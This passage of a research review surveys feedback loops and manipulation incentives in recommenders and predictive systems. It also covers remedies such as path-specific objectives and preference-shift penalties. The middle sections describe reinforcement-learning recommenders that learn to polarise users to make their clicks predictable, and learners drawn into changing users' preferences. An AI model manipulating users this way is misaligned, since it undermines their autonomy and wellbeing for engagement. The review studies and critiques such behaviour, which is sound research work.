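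The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, but it requires a training method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The paper's examples of such methods rely on convex losses, which have no separate dips where training could get stuck. Large neural networks do not have convex losses, and companies usually release their latest model rather than a random earlier one, so the result offers little direct assurance about systems such as Cursor's.

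In *performative reinforcement learning*, the policy can change both the rewards for actions and how one state leads to another. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a small simulation with five states and four actions, in which the reward for each action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. A policy that chooses all four equally often gets 0.25 from each, so retraining favours none of them and the policy never changes. If the policy always chose the same action, however, the reward for that action would be 1. The paper's method, which is designed to find the optimal policy, improved on the initial policy, while repeated retraining left it unchanged.

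*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that Farina and Perdomo's result carries over only partly. In its main example, a policy must survive a series of stages, choosing at each between a safe action and one that risks ending the run. The same action is safe at every stage, but which one depends on the policy, because the environment always takes the form in which that policy does worse.

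Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action carries a 20% risk at each. A mixture of policies that choose almost evenly between the two actions can meet both forms of the environment about equally often. It survives each stage with a probability of about 0.9, and all ten about 35% of the time. In the resulting data, a change at any single stage would gain nothing, but a policy that always chose the same action would have survived every time in one form of the environment and 11% of the time in the other, an average of 55%. An operator who retrained on that data would have good reason to switch to such a policy. The environment would then take the form that is worse for the new policy, and survival would fall to 11%.

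Mandal proves that no mixture in this example is stable against such wholesale changes, but that an operator can get close to stability if the policy can shift the environment only within a limited range. The paper contains no experiments, and its example is a worst case, since the users of a video app are not trying to make it fail.

### A runaway loop in which nobody changes

Retraining can go wrong even if predictions have no effect on people, because a system such as Cursor's Tab may get feedback only on the cases it has chosen. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they discover on patrol, so areas without patrols add no discovered crimes to the records.

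The simplest version of the model has one officer and two areas, A and B, whose true crime rates never change. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, B accounts for 52.4% of new records at first. But once 60% of the balls belong to B, it receives 60% of the visits and 62.3% of the new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of existing ones, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random level, with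 odds that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer goes. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the paper's formula assigns 53.6% of patrols to B, close to the correct 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error entirely, but in this example they reduce a total failure to a minor one. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the reports are accurate, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

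Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries. If one area receives 90% of patrols and the other 10%, the police leave 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those discovered in the second out of the data. The remaining counts then reflect the crime rates. Discarding records corrects a distortion here, although it introduced one when Cursor discarded Composer's broken tool calls. In simulations, the remedy brought patrols roughly into line with the assumed crime rates. Because the remedy changes only which records count, this result also supports their diagnosis that selective observation drives the loop.

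The simulations used police records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use based on public health data. When the two areas with the most recorded incidents were compared, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. PredPol, a commercial program, fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split. No patrols followed these predictions, so the results are not evidence about what happened in Oakland. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the predictions are also performative, because they would change the crime rates themselves.

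### Do recommenders change tastes or only choices?

Selective observation and real changes in people may both affect a recommender's data. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) isolates the effect of retraining by simulating 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round, every user picks one item based on how much they expect to like it and how high it is on their list. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if they expect to like it more than six times as much. The paper reports similar results with other position effects.

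One study compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round on all the choices so far. It measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. The benchmark was how alike the same two users would be if they received ideal recommendations, based on their true tastes. After a single round of training, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than the benchmark, and then the effect faded. With retraining every round, the excess similarity kept growing for every recommender except one that chose at random, and users did not like their choices any better. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

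Recommending the most popular items made the whole population most alike. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, which tested a loop of this kind on real people. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. The researchers measured each song's quality in a control condition and found that it predicted success poorly. Everyone within a setting saw the same ranking, so the experiment supports the claim about popularity but not the one about personalised recommendations.

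*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows a user's interests to change and calls them *degenerate* if they drift without limit from where they started. In the weak form, interests may return between excursions, while in the strong form they head for an extreme and stay there.

The strong form follows if the app keeps showing an item forever, no single showing changes the user's interest by more than a fixed amount, and an interest that is already strong or weak enough tends to move further in the same direction. The weak form requires only some chance of a rise when interest is high and some chance of a fall when it is low. Even an interest that usually returns to the middle can meet the weak form, because over unlimited time chance will eventually carry it past any bound.

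The practical warning therefore depends on whether interests reinforce themselves. In the paper's simplest model, each showing multiplies the user's interest by 1 + k and adds a constant. If the constant is 0, interest grows by 10% with each showing when k is 0.1 and shrinks by 10%, eventually fading away, when k is −0.1. Boredom would make k negative, but the paper has no data on real viewers to show whether growth or decline is more common.

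When interests reinforce themselves, the recommender influences how fast they drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. One recommender knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five. It drove interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and much faster than random choice, so better predictions can make drift worse. Adding a little random noise to this recommender's rankings sped up the drift, because it brought up items that reinforced interest more strongly, but larger amounts slowed it down. The most effective remedies were constant exploration and a growing pool of items, which meant the app did not have to keep repeating itself.

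Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a user's interests directly. They cite a study of the film recommendation site MovieLens, which found that users were recommended, and engaged with, a narrower range of films over time. This pattern could arise in Chaney and colleagues' model, where tastes are fixed, or in Jiang and colleagues' model, where they change. A record of narrowing choices is therefore not enough by itself to show that a recommender has changed what people like.

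## When does a reward favour changing the user?

Suppose the video app must choose between two videos. Viewers watch video A for 6 minutes, and it leaves them unchanged, so they also watch the next video for 6 minutes. They watch video B for only 5 minutes, but it changes them in a way that makes them watch the next video for 9. An app with a horizon of one video picks A. With a horizon of two videos and a discount factor of γ, the totals are

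A: 6 + 6γ

B: 5 + 9γ

B has the higher return when 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.9, for example, B's return is 13.1 and A's is 11.4. If the change in the viewer is permanent and the horizon is infinite, choosing B loses one minute once and gains three minutes on every later video, so the threshold falls to 1/4.

The calculation does not depend on what video B does to the viewer. The reward is the same whether the video explains the rules of chess, so that the viewer enjoys the chess match that follows, or makes them too angry to stop watching.

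Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system with a short horizon cannot learn a plan that takes many steps, and it has less time to make up for the reward it loses by showing something like video B. But a short horizon can also keep the system from accounting for later harm. Clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a one-step optimiser chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

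Carroll and colleagues also prove that lengthening the horizon can make it optimal to influence the user. Their theorem covers a user with two possible sets of preferences who cannot return to the original set after a change. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, changing the user is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon.

### An outer loop can restore the incentive

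*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's users or inputs caused by the system's own outputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its readers like, or by driving some readers away and attracting others. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

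Krueger and colleagues built two simple "unit tests" to find out when a learner exploits such shifts. In one, the learner predicts two numbers, and the best guess for both is 0. If it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other varies less at the next step. A wrong guess now therefore makes later predictions easier, much as exaggerated predictions helped the performatively optimal model in the cooking example.

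The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating is like playing video B because it gives up reward now to improve the situation later. With γ at 0, the learner should ignore that later benefit and defect, and learners with ordinary training almost always did.

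The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although γ was still 0. Training within each learner still favoured defecting, but the outer loop compared learners by their latest scores. This favoured learners that had recently cooperated, because they were playing in better conditions.

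Even without an outer loop, setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that a learner will defect. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can then estimate a higher value for cooperating in the current round, even though the higher reward comes from having cooperated in the previous one.

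Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner plays in that copy next, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the cooperator. This brought cooperation down almost to its original level, except with small populations and very short intervals, where it could still reach 20%.

A company could create an outer loop of this kind unintentionally. Suppose it gives each of several one-step recommenders its own group of users for a month, then keeps the recommender with the most engagement on the last day. A recommender that has made its users easier to please has an advantage, even though the company trained no recommender to look beyond the next click. Reassigning users at random every day would work like context swapping, because each recommender would inherit users whom the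 others had changed.

Context swapping might not be enough, however. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users always became more interested in any topic it put at the top. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end. Swapping stopped the recommenders from fitting one group of users too closely. This made them more accurate, so they kept showing people their favourite topic, which strengthened their interest in it.

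### Polarising users to make them predictable

In these experiments, the learners had a short horizon and the incentive to influence was accidental. Many newer recommenders use reinforcement learning specifically to increase engagement over a long horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study what such a system might learn. They say *user tampering* occurs when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

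Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The five users range from strong left to strong right. The strong left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The simulation assumes that an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with basic Q-learning, which can provably find the best policy for this problem.

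For left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles to infer each user's type from their clicks. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, when these users had become more left-wing, it showed them left-wing articles. For right-wing users it did the reverse. Centrists did not respond to polarising content, and the recommender gave them what they already liked. It applied the same strategy to users with preferences it had not been trained on. Language models trained on user approval can also learn to single out users who are susceptible to manipulation.

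A rough calculation shows why first showing the strong left-wing user right-wing articles increases total clicks. Each right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks compared with a left-wing one. If eight were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles from 40% to the 75% limit, the recommender would lose 2.4 expected clicks. Each later left-wing article would then gain 0.35 expected clicks, so seven of them would make up the loss.

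Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then recommends only the source with the most clicks per article. The rule earned similar rewards, so they conclude that safer policies can do about as well, although training led to the unsafe policy each time. The comparison is imperfect because the ten random recommendations will include some from the opposing side, which also polarise users. Still, it suggests that an operator could avoid deliberate tampering without losing much engagement.

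Proving that a live recommender tampers with its users would be much harder than proving that a simulated one does. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. A programmer can remove that effect from a simulator but not from real people.

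### Control incentives in causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no simulation. The designer draws a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the system's decision, the reward and the relevant variables between them, with arrows from causes to effects. An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. In the paper's example, a recommender is rewarded for clicks. Its posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence opinions. If opinions changed but did not affect clicks, the change would be a side effect and the recommender would have no incentive to cause it.

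A system formally has a control incentive on a variable if letting its decision affect that variable separately from everything else would change the reward. In the video example, suppose the app could play video A but have video B's effect on the viewer. It would earn 6 + 9γ instead of 6 + 6γ, so it has a control incentive on the viewer's state whenever γ is above 0. When γ is below 1/3, the app still picks A, because it can only get B's effect by playing B, and the later gain would not make up for B's lower immediate reward. An incentive is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that a system will act on it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives, and that designers must already know what causes what.

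Control feedback is a loop that runs while the system is in use, whereas a control incentive is a relationship between the system's decisions, the variables they affect and the reward. Either can exist without the other. An app that reacts to every skip has control feedback, but it has no incentive to change the viewer's tastes if its reward comes only from videos that don't affect them. An app that fixes a playlist of ten videos in advance and ignores how the viewer responds has no control feedback, but it may still have an incentive to put video B first if its reward is total watch time.

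However, control feedback can make an incentive more dangerous. The tampering recommender, for example, had to observe clicks to know which way to polarise each user. Behavioural feedback turns the incentive into a policy.

An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention formally and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Such a path can exist even when the agent does not intend the outcome.

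Everitt and colleagues propose changing the recommender's reward to the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, because the prediction stays the same. The model must predict what the user would have clicked without the influence of earlier posts, for instance by learning how many clicks each post gets when people see it on its own.

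Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. A user who develops an interest in politics would keep getting few political articles because the model was out of date. Updating the model from the user's recent clicks would reintroduce the recommender's own influence.

### Scoring a system as if the user had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this remedy. They call part of the environment *delicate* if designers cannot easily specify a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their main example is people's political beliefs. They propose a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part, so designers do not have to specify which beliefs are desirable.

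To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action and works out how the delicate part would have developed under it. The system then gets the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed that way. If playing A is the default in the video example, the viewer's state after B is set to what it would have been after A. B then scores 5 + 6γ and A scores 6 + 6γ, so A scores higher at every discount factor.

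Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the robot gets no credit for clearing the way, so it has no incentive to move the person and takes the long path. It still responds to the person's position, and takes the short path if the person is already in the river for some other reason.

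The method has two serious limits. First, when decisions have consequences over several steps, an operator generally cannot estimate the path-specific effects from experiments, even with a perfect A/B test, and needs a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect. Second, a system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. In the rerun of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, without much loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw.

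The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that it withstands influence that the training does not favour. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter many competing influences. But they add that if the content people find most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender will radicalise them just by serving their current interests.

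### Penalising unsafe shifts

Measuring the influence and penalising it directly would also catch side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before releasing a new recommender, operators predict how it would change users' preferences, using a model trained on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose.

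The operator also needs a way to tell which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust to be reasonably harmless and flag anything far from them, without trying to define harm. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" change that would occur if the user chose from random selections of items, which stands in for having no recommender.

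The distance is the amount of engagement that depends on the change in preferences. If a user now values a set of videos at 8 but would have valued them at 3 under safe preferences, the distance is 5. The penalised reward adds the value of the recommended items under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who began with similar tastes. By design, users with certain other tastes made less random choices, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The recommenders achieved these scores:

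| Preferences used to score the items | One-step, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | One-step, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would have valued negatively under their initial or natural preferences. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, though not as far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users close to the safe shifts.

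Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalty leaves the system with less engagement than the one-step recommender had without any penalty, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. The other two rows would be expected to improve, since the penalised reward included both of them. The penalty would be just as strong against a change that users welcomed, unless the change resembled one of the safe shifts.

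### Which preferences should count?

Adding up three sets of preferences avoids the choice between them, which Carroll and colleagues examine in their 2024 paper. The standard model in reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process*, has a single reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has one for each state of mind the person might be in. An action can change the person's state of mind, and therefore the reward function they would use to judge that action.

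The main example is Bob, a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He values the first one at −100 and each later one at 100. Showing him one at each of three steps therefore totals 100, more than the 0 from doing nothing, but the total is −300 by his original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. More data about Bob would not resolve the ambiguity, because the model already includes everything he would want in either state of mind. They also point out that the influence can seem good in a different story with the same numbers, such as one where Bob is a child who dreads the piano and comes to love it.

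They compare eight ways to decide which preferences count. The table assumes that Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Would the system show Bob conspiracy theories? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each moment | Yes, if the horizon is longer than two steps | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Yes, even with a horizon of one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
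| Initial | Those he has at the start | No | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | His current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | His current ones, with a horizon of one step | No | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
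| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to judge |
| Unambiguous improvement ("ParetoUD") | Every set he could come to have | No | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come closest to the real-time rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Everitt and colleagues' separate preference model is a version of the initial rule, which seems the natural alternative. The initial rule protects Bob only because he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he already believed them when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him and would draw him back if he lost interest. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about whole societies, because a system tied to people's past preferences fits them less and less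 as their values change.

The initial rule can also favour changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy.

The last rule in the table permits influence only if the result is at least as good as having no system under every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be made better under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. A maths tutor might pass if pupils approve of the lessons both before and after they learn to enjoy maths. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Because any set of preferences can rule out a policy, a single sufficiently strange one can block a policy that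 is welcome under all the others.

None of the eight is satisfactory everywhere, and there is probably no general formula, but a designer can still choose sensibly for a particular product. The initial rule may suit someone who asks for help to stop gambling, since the point is to override later urges, but it would suit a student choosing a career much less well. The choice is a moral one, and a designer who uses an engagement reward makes it by default.

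### Is influence always a problem?

Every useful system influences people, and teaching and therapy exist to change them, so a reward that favours influence is not necessarily harmful. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that many preferences are not settled until something prompts them. People express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Schools deliberately cultivate tolerance, and health services try to reduce the desire to smoke. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's choices is neutral, and that designers should govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed.

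This is a good argument against trying to eliminate influence. Krueger and colleagues draw a related distinction between a system with no incentive to change people's preferences and one with an incentive to preserve them. The second system would have a reason to keep good arguments away from its users.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of engagement rewards. The tampering recommender polarised people because polarised users clicked more predictably, not because polarisation was good for them or because they liked it. A reward for watch time gives a chess lesson and an enraging video the same score if each leads to the same amount of viewing. A good teacher also changes people, but pupils, parents and colleagues can judge the change by standards other than engagement, and can object to it.

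Deciding which changes are legitimate requires knowing how they came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that when people's moral preferences shift over time, an AI system should follow changes that reflect careful thought but might ignore others. Two users could make the same change of opinion, one after weighing the evidence and the other after weeks of one-sided recommendations, and their click logs might look identical.

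In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI systems that promote a position, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or wanted AI to be impartial. That finding concerns open advocacy, whereas the recommenders in these simulations took no position and disclosed nothing, so users would have had no chance to object.

### What can simulated users show?

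In each of these simulations, the researchers wrote the effect on users into the program. Krueger and colleagues assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarise people. They cite field research that found such an effect, but describe their version of it as greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the recommender could shift users towards tastes that yield more engagement. The simulations therefore cannot show whether real people respond in these ways, or how strongly.

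The simulations are better evidence about learning algorithms than about users. If changing users in some way increases reward, standard methods can find that strategy without being programmed to look for it, sometimes with a horizon of only one step. This finding does not depend on the simulated users being realistic. But finding a strategy is far easier with three news sources and unlimited practice than with millions of videos, where the effect of a single recommendation on a person's tastes may be tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what they click. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test deep Q-learning, which large recommenders would be more likely to use and which is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

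A model of users trained on real records would reduce the need for assumptions, so Carroll and colleagues tested this approach in a 2022 paper. Because their users were simulated, they could compare the model's estimates with the true values. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of the manipulative one's items under users' natural preferences, giving 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. For the penalised recommender, it gave 3.88 when the true value was 4.57. An operator with real users would have only the estimates, which in this case would show a gap of 1.83 instead of 5.66.

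## How do people adapt to what a system rewards?

The simulated users who became polarised or easier to please changed only in ways researchers had programmed. Real people can also guess what a system scores and act on the guess. A viewer may withhold a "like" to avoid a run of similar videos, and a publisher may write headlines that start arguments because arguments bring comments. The operator's data then depend on people's beliefs about the system as well as their tastes.

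### Listeners who try to train the recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) study *strategization*, where users change how they respond to content to shape what the system shows them later. Naive users give whatever response they enjoy most at the moment, while strategic users plan over a horizon, as a recommender does, and also consider the recommendations that their response will bring.

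Suppose someone would get 2 points of enjoyment from a cat video. They believe watching it will fill the next five places in their feed with more cat videos, worth 1 point each, whereas skipping it will bring five varied videos worth 2 points each. Watching gives 2 + 5 = 7 points and skipping gives 0 + 10 = 10, so a strategic user skips a video they would have enjoyed. If they instead believe the app registers only likes, they can watch the video without liking it and get 2 + 10 = 12 points. What the app records about this person therefore depends on how they think the app works.

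Cen and colleagues tested for such behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Everyone listened to randomly chosen popular songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

Cen and colleagues told half the participants that the study was meant to find out what music the general population likes. They told the other half that the player would learn their own preferences and recommend music to them at the end, which gave them a reason to plan ahead. Before the second session, they also divided all the participants at random into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to the time spent on each song,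 and told the third nothing about the algorithm. The songs stayed random in every group, so better or worse recommendations cannot explain any difference in behaviour.

Participants who had read that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as those who had read that listening time mattered. (The group averages, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, give a ratio of 1.8.) Compared with the group that had no information, the first group rated 2.9 more songs and the second 3.0 fewer. The second group seemed to vary its listening time more from song to song, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

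The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. Participants who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

### Were participants just following hints?

People who read that likes matter might press "like" more because they think the experimenters want them to. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results. First, participants changed some behaviours that their instructions did not mention. The group who read about listening time pressed "like" less often, and participants who expected recommendations made more use of controls such as pause and rewind. Second, each participant read only one description of the study's purpose, so they could not easily guess what the researchers were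 comparing. Third, younger and older participants responded differently. The promise of recommendations led to 5.6 more fast skips among people under 35 and only 1.3 more among older people. The third reason is the weakest, because people of different ages might also try to please an experimenter in different ways.

Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign that the information about the algorithm mattered more to participants who expected recommendations, as it should have if participants used it to improve their own recommendations. Those who expected none may have wanted to convey their tastes anyway, or they may have brought habits from Spotify, but some may simply have done what the information seemed to suggest. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore less ambiguous evidence of strategization than the 1.9 ratio.

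After the experiment, participants answered a question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described strategizing on their own platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted people to agree. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across those sessions.

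Some people also try to influence what others see. In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 92 thought their interactions affected their own recommendations, and 32 had interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence other people's feeds. One wanted to help small creators grow.

People's accounts of their online behaviour do not always match what they do. When X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing who had liked a post, users could like controversial posts with less risk to their reputations. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compared risky posts with safer ones and found that the change had little effect on engagement, despite users' stated preferences. The study concerns reputation, not recommendations, but it is a reason to treat the 47% with caution.

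### What a "like" tells the operator

Suppose a listener enjoys 30 of the 100 songs an app plays. While she thinks the app ignores likes, she presses the like button for only 10 of those 30. She then hears that likes affect what it plays, so she presses the button for 24 songs she enjoys and 6 that she doesn't, because she wants more from the same artists. The app now records 30 likes instead of 10, although her tastes have not changed.

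| | She thinks likes are ignored | She thinks likes count |
|---|---|---|
| Songs liked | 10 | 30 |
| Share of liked songs that she enjoys | 100% | 80% |
| Share of enjoyed songs that she likes | 33% | 80% |

The app now has likes for many more of the songs she enjoys, but each like is a less reliable sign that she enjoys the song. Whether the data have improved depends on their use. Her 6 extra likes might help a recommender choose artists, but a model that estimates how much she enjoys each song would get those 6 wrong. A "more like this" button would let her ask for the artist without marking the song as liked.

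Cen and colleagues' survey includes adaptations that improve the record of a user's tastes and others that make it worse. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band. Another kept several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations, which probably makes the main account a better record of their tastes. A third deliberately made the record worse by liking videos they disliked, and even leaving the room while such videos played, so that YouTube could not pigeonhole them.

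Strategization can also mislead an operator who compares two algorithms. Cen and colleagues imagine a new algorithm that gets more clicks than the old one. Users might prefer it, or they might like its suggestions less and be clicking more to push it towards something else. Randomly assigning users to the two algorithms would not remove this ambiguity, because users' reasons for clicking could differ between the groups.

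In Perdomo and colleagues' theory of retraining, the data depend on the model a company releases. In the music player, a short description changed the data even though songs were still chosen at random. A company could therefore shift its training data by rewriting a help page, and a model trained on earlier likes would give wrong estimates of preference from the new ones.

### Authors who learn from approval

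People who post on social media are rewarded with likes and shares. The ranking algorithm affects the size of this reward because it determines how many people see a post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) investigated whether approval for outrage leads people to express more of it.

Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. A text classifier, trained on 26,000 labelled tweets, identified moral outrage about as reliably as expert readers. The researchers then compared the approval that each user's outrage received on one day with how much outrage the user expressed on the next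 day they tweeted. They adjusted for factors such as follower numbers, how much the user tweeted, and approval for other tweets.

When users got twice their usual likes and shares for expressing outrage, such as 10 per tweet instead of 5, the model predicted that they would express 2–3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over time and across a network. But the effect was weaker for users with a longer history on Twitter, so it would be wrong to compound 2–3% every day. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that these data cannot establish cause and effect.

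Two experiments with 120 participants each tested causation in a simulated version of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets, which were mostly outraged for one group and all neutral for the other. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants in both groups chose them more often as the task went on. If the odds ratio of 1.10 is per trial, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice.

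In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the group that had seen a neutral feed. Participants in that group learned to choose neutral tweets at least as readily as the others learned to choose outrage, which suggests that people can learn to post whatever earns approval. But participants were instructed to seek likes, and they chose between tweets that other people had written. The experiments therefore show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but they are weaker evidence of how much people care about those rewards on a real platform.

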